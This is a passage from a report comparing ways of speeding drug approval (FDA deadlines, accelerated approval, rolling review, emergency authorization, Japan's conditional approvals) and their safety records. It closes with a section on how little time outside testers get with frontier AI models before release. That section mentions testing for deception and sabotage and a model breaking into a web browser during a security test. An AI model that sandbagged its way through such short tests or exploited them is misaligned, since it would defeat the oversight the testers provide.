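*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* valued each drug's earlier arrival using its sales. The working paper put the gain to consumers at $5 billion to $19 billion and the total gain, including company profits, at $18 billion to $31 billion. The paper then converted the total into years of life, at about $100,000 each. The version published in 2008 put the gain at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

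They estimated the loss from drugs that companies had submitted under the new law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They attributed all the harm from these drugs to faster review, even though some of them would probably have passed a slower review too. The estimated loss was at most 56,000 life-years, less than half the smallest estimate of the gain.

The comparison favors faster review less strongly than it appears to. The estimated loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, where a rushed review might have missed a warning or set too high a dose. The estimated gain counts spending as a benefit, but insurers pay for many drugs, and patients often buy a new drug before anybody knows how much it improves on older ones. The gain also includes company profits, converted into years of life. Philipson and colleagues make a good case that waiting does a lot of harm, but the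 ratio of gain to loss is much less certain.

### Why approvals bunch before a deadline

Suppose a drug has been under review for 11 months and the deadline is at 12. If the FDA approves it now, the drug counts toward the 90 percent target. Once the deadline passes, the drug can no longer count, so the agency gains much less by hurrying. We would therefore expect many approvals just before the deadline and fewer just after.

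Carpenter and colleagues tested this on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting, after adjusting for staff numbers and the largest companies. These are their figures for standard drugs, where a higher number means a higher relative chance of approval that month:

| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
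|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | **7.8** |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | **11.7** | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did. No other likely cause for the shift is apparent, and drugs submitted before 1993 show no such peak. The drop after the 10-month deadline is less clear than the drop after the 12-month one, and could be due to chance. For priority drugs, the figure peaked at 17.5 in month six, compared with 2.1 in month four and 1.5 in month eight.

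So the deadline affected when the FDA approved drugs, even with staff numbers held constant. Whether it also made the decisions worse depends on what reviewers would have done with more time.

At the end of a review, the FDA and the company settle the label, which tells doctors the dose, the warnings and which patients should not take the drug. The agency may also hold a public meeting of outside advisers at this stage. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that deadlines left too little time to consult advisers and made them rush the labels. A rushed label may give too high a dose or fail to warn of a dangerous combination, so even a drug worth approving can do avoidable harm.

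Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs of this in the use of advisory committees. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go to a committee than earlier drugs. Among the drugs reviewed under deadlines, those approved in the last two months before the deadline also seemed less likely to go to one, but this difference was significant in only one of their two models.

### The dispute over safety

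In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight increase to a very large one.

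Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and the result was not robust. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. Their longer follow-up, published in 2012, compared 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and how many drugs already treated the disease. The ranges below are calculated from its standard errors.

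| Later event | Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, compared with others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling one form of the drug | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Two of the FDA critics and a colleague (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) responded again in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that this data set also had several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. With clean data and plausible controls, they found no robust or significant link. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the critics were defending their agency's record and Carpenter was defending his earlier paper.

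The most obvious alternative explanation is that harder cases take longer. If a drug's trial data are clean, reviewers can approve it early. If the data contain a worrying signal, they may take until the deadline. Drugs approved at the deadline would then cause more safety problems even if nobody had rushed the reviews.

One problem with this explanation is that the hardest cases should run past the deadline, which puts them in the comparison group, and that group had fewer safety problems. But many of the drugs that ran past the deadline went through a second review cycle. They could be safer because of the extra scrutiny, which would support Carpenter's view that time matters, or because the FDA had already rejected the worst of them. It is hard to tell which, because neither side's data include drugs that never won approval.

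Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a more independent test in *JAMA* in 2017. They followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, and counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety communications. About a third of the products had at least one such event. Products approved close to a review deadline had these events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

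They also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those reviewed more slowly. A fast review doesn't make a drug safer, so the most likely reason is that reviewers move quickly when the evidence is good. The same kind of selection could explain the deadline effect. It also means a quick review is not a warning sign in itself.

### Approvals in December

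A regulator can also rush when it has no formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15 percent of US drug approvals came in December, about twice what an even spread would give. In a sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, the December share was 21 percent. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the US, and before Lunar New Year in Asia. The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, so annual targets can't explain the December increase. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

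Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The difference is clearly statistically significant in the European data but falls just short of the usual threshold in the US data. It was larger in years when more of the approvals came in December, as we would expect if reviewers were hurrying.

Cohen and colleagues examined the harder-cases explanation in more detail than the deadline studies did. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or how they worked, and they had not spent longer under review. Adjusting for disease, market size and priority status made little difference. The researchers also checked whether companies timed risky applications to fall due in December, and found that drugs due that month were no riskier than others.

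If drugs due in December were no riskier, the excess presumably came from drugs that were due at another time but that regulators finished reviewing in December. Regulators chose those drugs, possibly for reasons that the data do not record, and those reasons could still explain some of the excess.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and Europe. They assume that the extra reports reflect real harm that a less hurried review would have prevented, so the estimate is a guide to the possible size of the problem, not a count of deaths. They also say that rushing could leave patients better off if regulators are normally too cautious. They suggest that regulators could re-examine in January the drugs they approved just before the holidays.

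Critics at the FDA challenged the safety results, but nobody seems to dispute that approvals bunch before deadlines. The evidence linking these approvals to later safety problems is weaker, but the link is still plausible because Downing found it in a separate sample and Cohen found something similar around informal deadlines. The estimated fivefold or sevenfold increase in withdrawals is unreliable because it is based on a handful of drugs and disputed data. Nobody has shown how much of the link is due to rushed reviews.

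Shortening the average review, with enough staff, has not been clearly shown to make drugs less safe, but a fixed deadline that arrives before the work is done might. The FDA seems to have taken some of this concern seriously, because in spring 2008, just as the dispute began, it started to follow its deadlines less strictly.

### Priority vouchers

The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher aimed to shorten reviews much further than the 1992 law had, to one to two months. It also came at a worse time for staffing. In an Associated Press report carried by PBS, seven current or recently departed FDA employees described anxiety and confusion about the program among staff already shaken by layoffs and buyouts.

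The program saved time partly by starting early. Companies could submit parts of an application as they finished them and had more contact with reviewers. After the review team reached its own recommendation, a council of senior officials and experts discussed it. The relevant FDA center kept the final decision, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Staff could extend a review past the target if they needed to, FDA said when it announced the second batch of vouchers.

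There is no full set of review times for the 12 voucher drugs that the FDA had approved by mid-November 2026. CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the voucher. This interval can be longer or shorter than the review time, because a company could receive a voucher before or after it applied for approval.

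Other comparisons make the program look faster than it was. Some vouchers went to new uses of approved drugs, and Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, said in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) that some of those reviews would probably have taken less than 10 months even without one. The commissioner, Marty Makary, called the approval of a Janssen cancer treatment in 55 days a record. RAPS reported that AgencyIQ, which analyzes regulation for industry, disputed this. One of the latest approvals, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs, according to McGovern.

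The problems reported so far concern politics, legal authority and staffing. Al-Faruque (2025) writes in *This Week* that FDA employees told STAT News they feared the program was becoming politicized. Officials were also unsure who had the legal authority to approve a voucher drug, since review scientists and their immediate supervisors had nearly always made approval decisions. CSPI warned that such short reviews could strain the agency's staff.

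CSPI also cited a study in which drugs from older expedited programs had a 38 percent higher rate of safety changes to their labels. But those programs covered drugs for serious diseases, and some changed the evidence companies had to provide, so the figure is only weak evidence about the effect of reviewing the same data faster.

It is too early to judge the safety of the voucher drugs. Among products in Downing's sample that had a safety event, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. No voucher drug has been on sale for half that long under its new approval. There have also been only 12 approvals, some of them for familiar drugs, so a study would detect only a very large effect.

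The voucher program may not produce many more cases. McGovern, citing Reuters, reports that the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May and that career scientists again control the timelines of the nine drugs still in the program. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency also seems to have stopped publishing its rejection letters. Those letters would have helped researchers study the drugs that the deadline papers had to leave out.

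### The missing measurement

These studies counted new drugs, withdrawals, warnings or side effects, or measured the value of earlier sales. None counted the patients who imported a drug, bought a copy or got early access while the FDA was deciding, so they can't show whether faster review reduced circumvention.

If Olson is right, taking 10 months off a review adds about 37 reports of serious reactions per drug in the first two years. To offset that on safety alone, faster review would have to prevent a similar amount of harm among people who use the drug before approval. This seems unlikely for most drugs, because few people get them early, and those with expanded access are under a doctor's care. It is more plausible for a drug like retatrutide, if its gray-market buyers switched to the approved version.

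Researchers could test this by comparing early-access requests and gray-market listings for similar drugs under priority and standard review, since the FDA's target is shorter for priority drugs. They could also study the drugs approved under the vouchers, which include a higher dose of Wegovy and orforglipron, a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly. If waiting for the FDA drives people to unapproved sellers, sales of unapproved versions of these drugs should have fallen soon after the early approvals, compared with sales of similar drugs still in trials.

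## Approving early and checking later, and how the designs compare

Because trials take far longer than the FDA's review, a regulator can save patients the most time by letting a drug go on sale with less evidence. The United States and Japan do this for some products, on condition that the company gathers the remaining evidence afterward. That condition protects patients only if companies finish their studies and regulators remove the drugs that fail.

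### How accelerated approval works

Suppose a company has a new drug for advanced lung cancer. To prove that it lengthens lives, the company would have to follow hundreds of patients until many of them died. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 in response to AIDS, the company can instead treat about a hundred patients and count how many have tumors that shrink. Tumor shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the benefit patients care about. If the disease is serious and the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, the FDA can approve the drug. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the drug gets regular approval. If it fails, or the company never completes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

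Early approvals usually rest on thin evidence. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that the FDA had since confirmed or withdrawn. The supporting trials had a median of 130 patients; 68 percent had no comparison group, and 84 percent relied on tumor response.

A surrogate can also miss harm. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumor growth. The drug did not lengthen patients' lives, and *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) links this to a rise in deaths from the treatment itself.

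### What the audits found

Three recent audits followed different groups of approvals. Tibau and colleagues checked cancer approvals as of August 2024. A year later, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) looked at cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group. *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (AJMC, 2025) summarizes a study of products for other diseases.

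| Approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 for cancer, 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 161 for cancer, no comparison group, 1992–2025 (Du and colleagues) | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| 50 for other diseases, 2013–2024 (AJMC) | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Many of the unconfirmed approvals are recent, so the last column is not a failure rate. Of the cancer approvals in the first row that the FDA had either confirmed or withdrawn, it had withdrawn 23 percent. Drugs that have only finished phase 1 have a much worse record, since about nine in ten never get through the remaining trials.

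But a drug can be "confirmed" without direct evidence that it benefits patients. Of the 19 products for other diseases that won regular approval, 10 did so on a surrogate again, and seven were judged on the same measure as the first time. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a similar finding for cancer drugs that won accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017 for delaying tumor growth and later won regular approval. A third of them had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life.

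Confirmatory trials often run late. RAPS reported that 54 percent of 177 such trials, for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021, missed their due dates. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue studies in January 2026. The median study was 4.6 months late, seven were more than a year late, and the worst was almost five years late. These figures don't show whether companies have improved, because the first is the share of trials that were ever late and the second is the number late on a single day.

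Tibau and colleagues found that failed cancer drugs kept their approval for a median of 3.8 years. The median was also 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial had already begun at approval, but 7.3 years when it had not. Companies that start trials early may also be better organized, so the early start may not explain the whole gap. Celebrex's approval for preventing bowel polyps lasted more than 12 years, the longest on the FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals (*Withdrawn*).

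The FDA often withdraws approval for one use of a drug while the drug stays on sale for others. On September 30, 2026, it withdrew approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown despite chemotherapy, because a later trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Zepzelca is still approved as part of another lung cancer treatment, so doctors can still prescribe it for the withdrawn use, though they may not want to. RAPS described a study of four such withdrawn uses in which prescribing fell after the bad trial results came out, in some cases long before the FDA acted.

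### What patients gained and lost

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), Naci, Shahzad and colleagues studied about 179,000 older Americans on Medicare who received cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that early access gave these patients about 76,000 more years of life in total, or roughly five months each. Three approvals produced 68 percent of that gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs that had not been shown to lengthen life. Seventeen percent took a drug for a use that the FDA later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

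The estimate probably overstates the benefit of early approval. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, the researchers assigned it to the use with a proven survival benefit. They also assumed that without accelerated approval, no patient would have had the drug until the confirmatory trial ended. In reality, some patients would have got it through expanded access, or for an unapproved use if it was already on sale. We would need to know how many to measure the effect on circumvention.

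*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning to the label, and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of regularly approved cancer drugs. The FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. Those 13 drugs may have been riskier, but companies probably also found more problems because they had to look.

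### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, clears clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019, after an early analysis predicted they would fail. Biogen later argued that fuller data from one trial showed the drug slowed mental decline. The other trial showed no benefit.

The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because it judged that clearing amyloid was likely to help. Three of the advisers resigned. Accelerated approval normally uses a surrogate because nobody has yet measured the real benefit. Biogen had already measured it in two large trials, but the results conflicted, and the FDA relied on the surrogate instead.

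The health department's inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three, including this one (HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). The FDA's files recorded 13 meetings with Biogen, but congressional investigators had found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*.

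The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report its confirmatory trial. Medicare limited the damage without waiting for the results, by covering the drug, initially priced at $56,000 a year, only for patients in approved studies. Few people took it, and in January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug without finishing the trial.

### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, using births before 37 weeks as a surrogate for the babies' health.

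Doctors had been using the hormone for years before approval, and pharmacies compounded it for about $10 to $20 a dose. The company priced Makena at $1,500 a dose. After an outcry, the FDA said it did not intend to act against pharmacies that kept making the cheap version. Approval therefore gave people a strong new reason to avoid the approved product. If they had been going around the FDA to save time, we would expect the opposite.

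In 2019 the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. About 11 percent of women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they took the drug or a placebo. In October 2020 the FDA proposed to withdraw approval, but the manufacturer contested it, and the process took 30 months. By then Makena had been on the market for 12 years, four of them after the trial had failed.

### What the 2022 reform changed

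In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. Companies now report progress on these trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug.

The first change matters because trials become harder to fill once patients can get the drug from their own doctors, as may have happened with ddI. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that, before the reform, cancer drugs took an average of three years to win regular approval if the trial was already running and 4.9 years if it started later. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that FDA reviewers had sometimes given companies years of notice about when they expected these trials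 to run, even without the new power.

The FDA has used the new withdrawal procedure in one contested case, that of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto. It removed the drug seven months after proposing to do so, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer center, still called the process "arduous" and said it kept reviewers from working on other drugs.

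The reform can explain only part of the recent rise in withdrawals. The FDA's list shows eight withdrawn cancer approvals before 2021 and 23 from 2021 to November 2024, but 14 of those 23 came before the law passed. The agency had already begun pressing companies whose trials had failed.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdraw a failed cancer approval fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to when the FDA approved the drugs, part of the fall is automatic, since a drug approved in 2020 could not have taken nine years to be withdrawn by 2024.

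The FDA also retains wide discretion. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, although the drug raised a missing muscle protein to less than 1 percent of normal. Key staff had thought at least 10 percent would be needed to predict a benefit. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirming that the drug works but still sells it. In two of the three cases that worried the inspector general, FDA leaders had said a company might lose its funding and stop research, according to AJMC (2025). The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its new council on accelerated approval must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without being carried out.

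The reform also does not cover drugs that receive regular approval but still require follow-up studies. Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, was approved in 2021 on condition that its maker run a safety study with 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled 21 patients by fall 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug may have caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was supposed to examine.

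### Rolling review

In an ordinary review, the FDA starts work when the company has submitted a complete application. In a rolling review, the company sends each part as it is ready, and reviewers examine the laboratory and manufacturing data while the main trial is still running. The standard for approval stays the same. Overlapping the review with the trial saves time, but it takes more of the regulator's staff time, some of which goes to products that then fail.

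The FDA began a version for cancer drugs, Real-Time Oncology Review, in 2018. Reviewers get the key trial results before the full application arrives. The first approval, for a new use of the breast cancer drug Kisqali, came less than a month after the company completed its submission. The program favors drugs with large benefits and simple trials. These drugs would probably have had quick reviews anyway, so a good safety record among them would be only weak evidence that the method is safe.

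The European Medicines Agency began reviewing data on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on October 6, 2020. The companies formally applied on December 1, and the agency recommended approval on December 21. Counted from the application, the review took 20 days, but the agency had already been reviewing data for eight weeks before that. It also had results from a trial with about 44,000 participants.

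Rolling review did not prevent all circumvention, because it can help only people who would wait for a trial to finish. In the first months of the pandemic, a group of scientists in Boston designed, mixed and took their own nasal vaccine. They began before any company had finished a large trial, so no review, however fast, could have given them an approved vaccine.

### Emergency authorization

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, if the product "may be effective" and its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks. This standard is lower than the one for approval, and the FDA can revoke the authorization when the evidence changes.

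On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized the use of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, from the national stockpile to treat patients hospitalized with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. The evidence for it came mostly from laboratory work and small studies. Results announced on June 5 from RECOVERY, a large British trial, showed that the drug did not reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 11 weeks after granting it, citing the lack of benefit and the risk of dangerous heart rhythms.

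That was much faster than any contested withdrawal of an accelerated approval, partly because no company was defending a product and a trial was already moving quickly. In Britain, the chief medical officers had urged doctors to enroll patients in trials and discouraged them from using unproven treatments elsewhere. About 1,500 patients received hydroxychloroquine in the RECOVERY trial, so their treatment produced evidence about whether the drug worked.

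The authorization did little to limit circumvention, because doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for any purpose. By the end of March, demand was so high that people who took it for lupus and arthritis faced shortages. Revoking the authorization did not stop doctors from prescribing the drug.

The FDA asked for much more from the vaccines it authorized under the same law, including a large trial and a median of two months' follow-up. It also watched for problems afterward. In April 2021 federal agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million doses. No trial of a practical size would have found a risk that small.

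### Japan's conditional approvals

Since 2014 Japan has let companies sell regenerative medicines, such as cell and gene therapies, once they have shown safety and a probable benefit. The approval is temporary, and before it expires the company must apply again with more data or stop selling.

HeartSheet, a patch grown from a patient's own muscle cells and placed on a failing heart, was one of the first treatments approved under Japan's conditional system. Japan approved it in 2015 based on a trial of seven patients with no comparison group (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025, *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*). After 26 weeks, a standard measure of how well the heart pumps was unchanged in five patients and worse in two. National insurance still covered the treatment, at about $99,000 per patient.

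The company had five years to report on 60 treated patients and 120 others. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten patients, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. The government extended the deadline by three years. The final data covered 49 treated patients and 102 others, and showed no benefit. In July 2024 a government committee refused full approval, and the company decided the next day to stop selling the treatment. Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked arteries in the legs, also failed its follow-up study, and its sponsor withdrew it.

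Stemirac, a stem cell treatment for spinal cord injury, won conditional approval in December 2018. In its original trial, 12 of 13 patients improved, but the trial had no comparison group, and some patients recover partly without treatment. On October 15, 2026, a government panel endorsed full approval (春夏冬, 2026, *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*). The health minister said Stemirac would be the first product to complete the conditional approval scheme, 12 years after the scheme began.

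Japan still accepts very small trials. In March 2026 it conditionally approved the world's first two treatments made from reprogrammed human cells, one for heart failure and one for Parkinson's disease. Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use* quotes a surgeon who objected that the studies had only seven or eight patients each and no randomized comparison groups.

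Conditional approval has not replaced the market for unapproved treatments. Under a companion law, Japanese clinics can sell cell treatments without even conditional marketing approval once a certified committee has reviewed their plans. Montana now allows something similar.

### Which designs reduced circumvention?

No design has been shown to reduce circumvention without weakening safety, and for most designs the effect on circumvention is unmeasured. The table shows the evidence for six designs. "Blank" means that this report has no measurement, although one may exist.

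| Design | Time saved | Evidence on circumvention | Evidence on safety | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers with deadlines | Average review fell from 31 months to under 17 | Blank | Withdrawals about as common as before; possible harm from approvals just before a deadline | Moderate on safety, but disputed |
| Rolling review | Weeks to months of review | Blank | Blank for cancer drugs; monitoring caught a rare vaccine risk | Weak |
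| Accelerated approval | About three years of development | Blank | Later safety action on 36 of 52 cancer drugs; 23% of settled cancer approvals withdrawn | Good on what became of the drugs; weak on added harm |
| Expanded access with data collection | Median program opens 10 months before approval | Brought early use under doctors' supervision; AIDS buyers' clubs carried on | Side effects reported, without a comparison group | Weak to moderate |
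| Right-to-try | FDA's check of up to 30 days | At most 21 products in six and a half years | Blank | Good on low use; none on safety |
| Legalized compounding | Whole wait for approval | Gray-market semaglutide sells alongside pharmacy versions | Blank for most peptides; one pharmacy's contaminated injections killed 64 people in 2012 | Weak |

In theory, accelerated approval should reduce circumvention the most, because it shortens the wait by years while a faster review shortens it by months. A patient with a year to live gains nothing from a drug that arrives in three years. The AIDS drug ddC could have provided a test, because the FDA approved it on a surrogate endpoint in June 1992, while buyers' clubs were selling it. If people bought it there because of the wait, club sales should have collapsed that summer, but no sales figures seem to exist.

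Accelerated approval may also help prevent looser laws. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organizations. Many saw accelerated approval as a defense against "safety-only" approval, under which companies could sell drugs without showing that they work. If desperate patients had no early route, Congress might create a looser one, as it did with right-to-try. This is only the opinion of people who work with the system, and Congress passed right-to-try even though accelerated approval had existed for 26 years.

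Expanded access is the most likely to have helped, because it put early use under a doctor's care, even if it did not reduce that use. Right-to-try is the least likely to have helped, because few companies took part and the public learned almost nothing about the patients.

### The features that matter

Starting the regulator's review early saves time without lowering the standard of evidence, and this is even more true of starting the confirmatory trial early. HeartSheet and Tavneos both show that it is harder for a company to recruit trial patients for a product it is already selling. Companies should therefore fill much of the trial before approval, while joining it is still the main way to get the drug.

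Early use should also produce data, as it did in the ddI program and does in France. Such data are useful for detecting harm, especially sudden and unusual harm, but are poor evidence of benefit because the patients have no comparison group and are often sicker than those in trials. A trial like RECOVERY is much better for measuring benefit, and it can be quick if most hospitals take part.

Requiring a company to finish gathering evidence after approval works only if there is a consequence for failing to do so. In the United States, an accelerated approval continues until the FDA acts to end it, so delay favors the company, whereas in Japan the approval expires and the company has to return with data. The Japanese default is better, but extending the deadline, as Japan did for HeartSheet, gives up part of the advantage. Japan also made a separate mistake by approving HeartSheet on data from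 seven patients that showed no sign of benefit, which a deadline for later evidence could not fix.

Withdrawing a drug is the hardest part of approving early, because by then patients are using it and some believe it helps them. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the muscle disease that Exondys 51 also treats, failed its main confirmatory test, but the FDA still gave it regular approval for children who could walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that Sarepta stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. A regulator that approves early will sometimes have to take away a drug that people want. Those people may then look for another way to get it, though nobody seems to have counted how many do.

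## How long outside testers get with AI models, and what happens when time is short

Unlike the FDA, outside testers of AI models can rarely delay a release. The developer decides whether they see a model before release, which version they get and for how long, and can launch the model before they finish.

### The record so far

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's safety testing, with each major release, and some cards state how long outside testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these statements, along with statements from the testers, for models released up to April 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it, so some figures may be wrong. METR's report does confirm that METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. The last two rows of the table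 below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

METR mainly tests how well models work on their own. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its US counterpart. SecureBio, a nonprofit, checks whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time before release |
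|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruiting began 7 months before; length of access unpublished |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks, including 3 of testing |
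| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | About 3 weeks |

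Two documents from 2025 suggest how long testers need. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that much time is often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

GPT-5 is the only model in the table released since the EU published its code in July 2025 that an outside tester may have had for twenty business days (four weeks). METR had it that long only if it kept its access until launch day, which is unclear. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report, but it had the versions OpenAI planned to launch for only the last six. Most of the other testers had two weeks or less.

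Testing time has not fallen steadily. It shrank a great deal between GPT-4 and o1-preview, but METR's time with OpenAI's models then grew to four weeks for GPT-5 before falling to two. The table's rows also cover different testers doing different work. A tester who has just examined GPT-6 can reuse most of the same tests on GPT-6.2, so a minor update may need less than 20 days. The table leaves out models for which nobody published a figure, including any that outside testers never saw. It also has no figure for METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the contents of that model's system card.

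### What testers do with the time

Testers first connect the model to their testing software, then look for the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability, because a badly set-up model looks weaker, and so safer, than it is. After running the tests, staff read transcripts of some runs to see why the model succeeded or failed, check the results and write a report for the developer.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a rough timetable for testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they raise concerns, AISI adds manual work, which takes another one to two weeks. The most thorough testing, in which experts attack the model at length or people try tasks with and without its help, can take several weeks. The first two stages take two to four weeks in total, so the 20-day standard leaves little or no time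 for the third. AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting the report before it gets the model.

Some tasks now take a model days. OpenAI's security experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used web browser. After 29 hours, it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Apollo had fast access to the same model for only two days. A tester can run many long tasks at once, but in two days it would have little time to study the result of one before starting the next.

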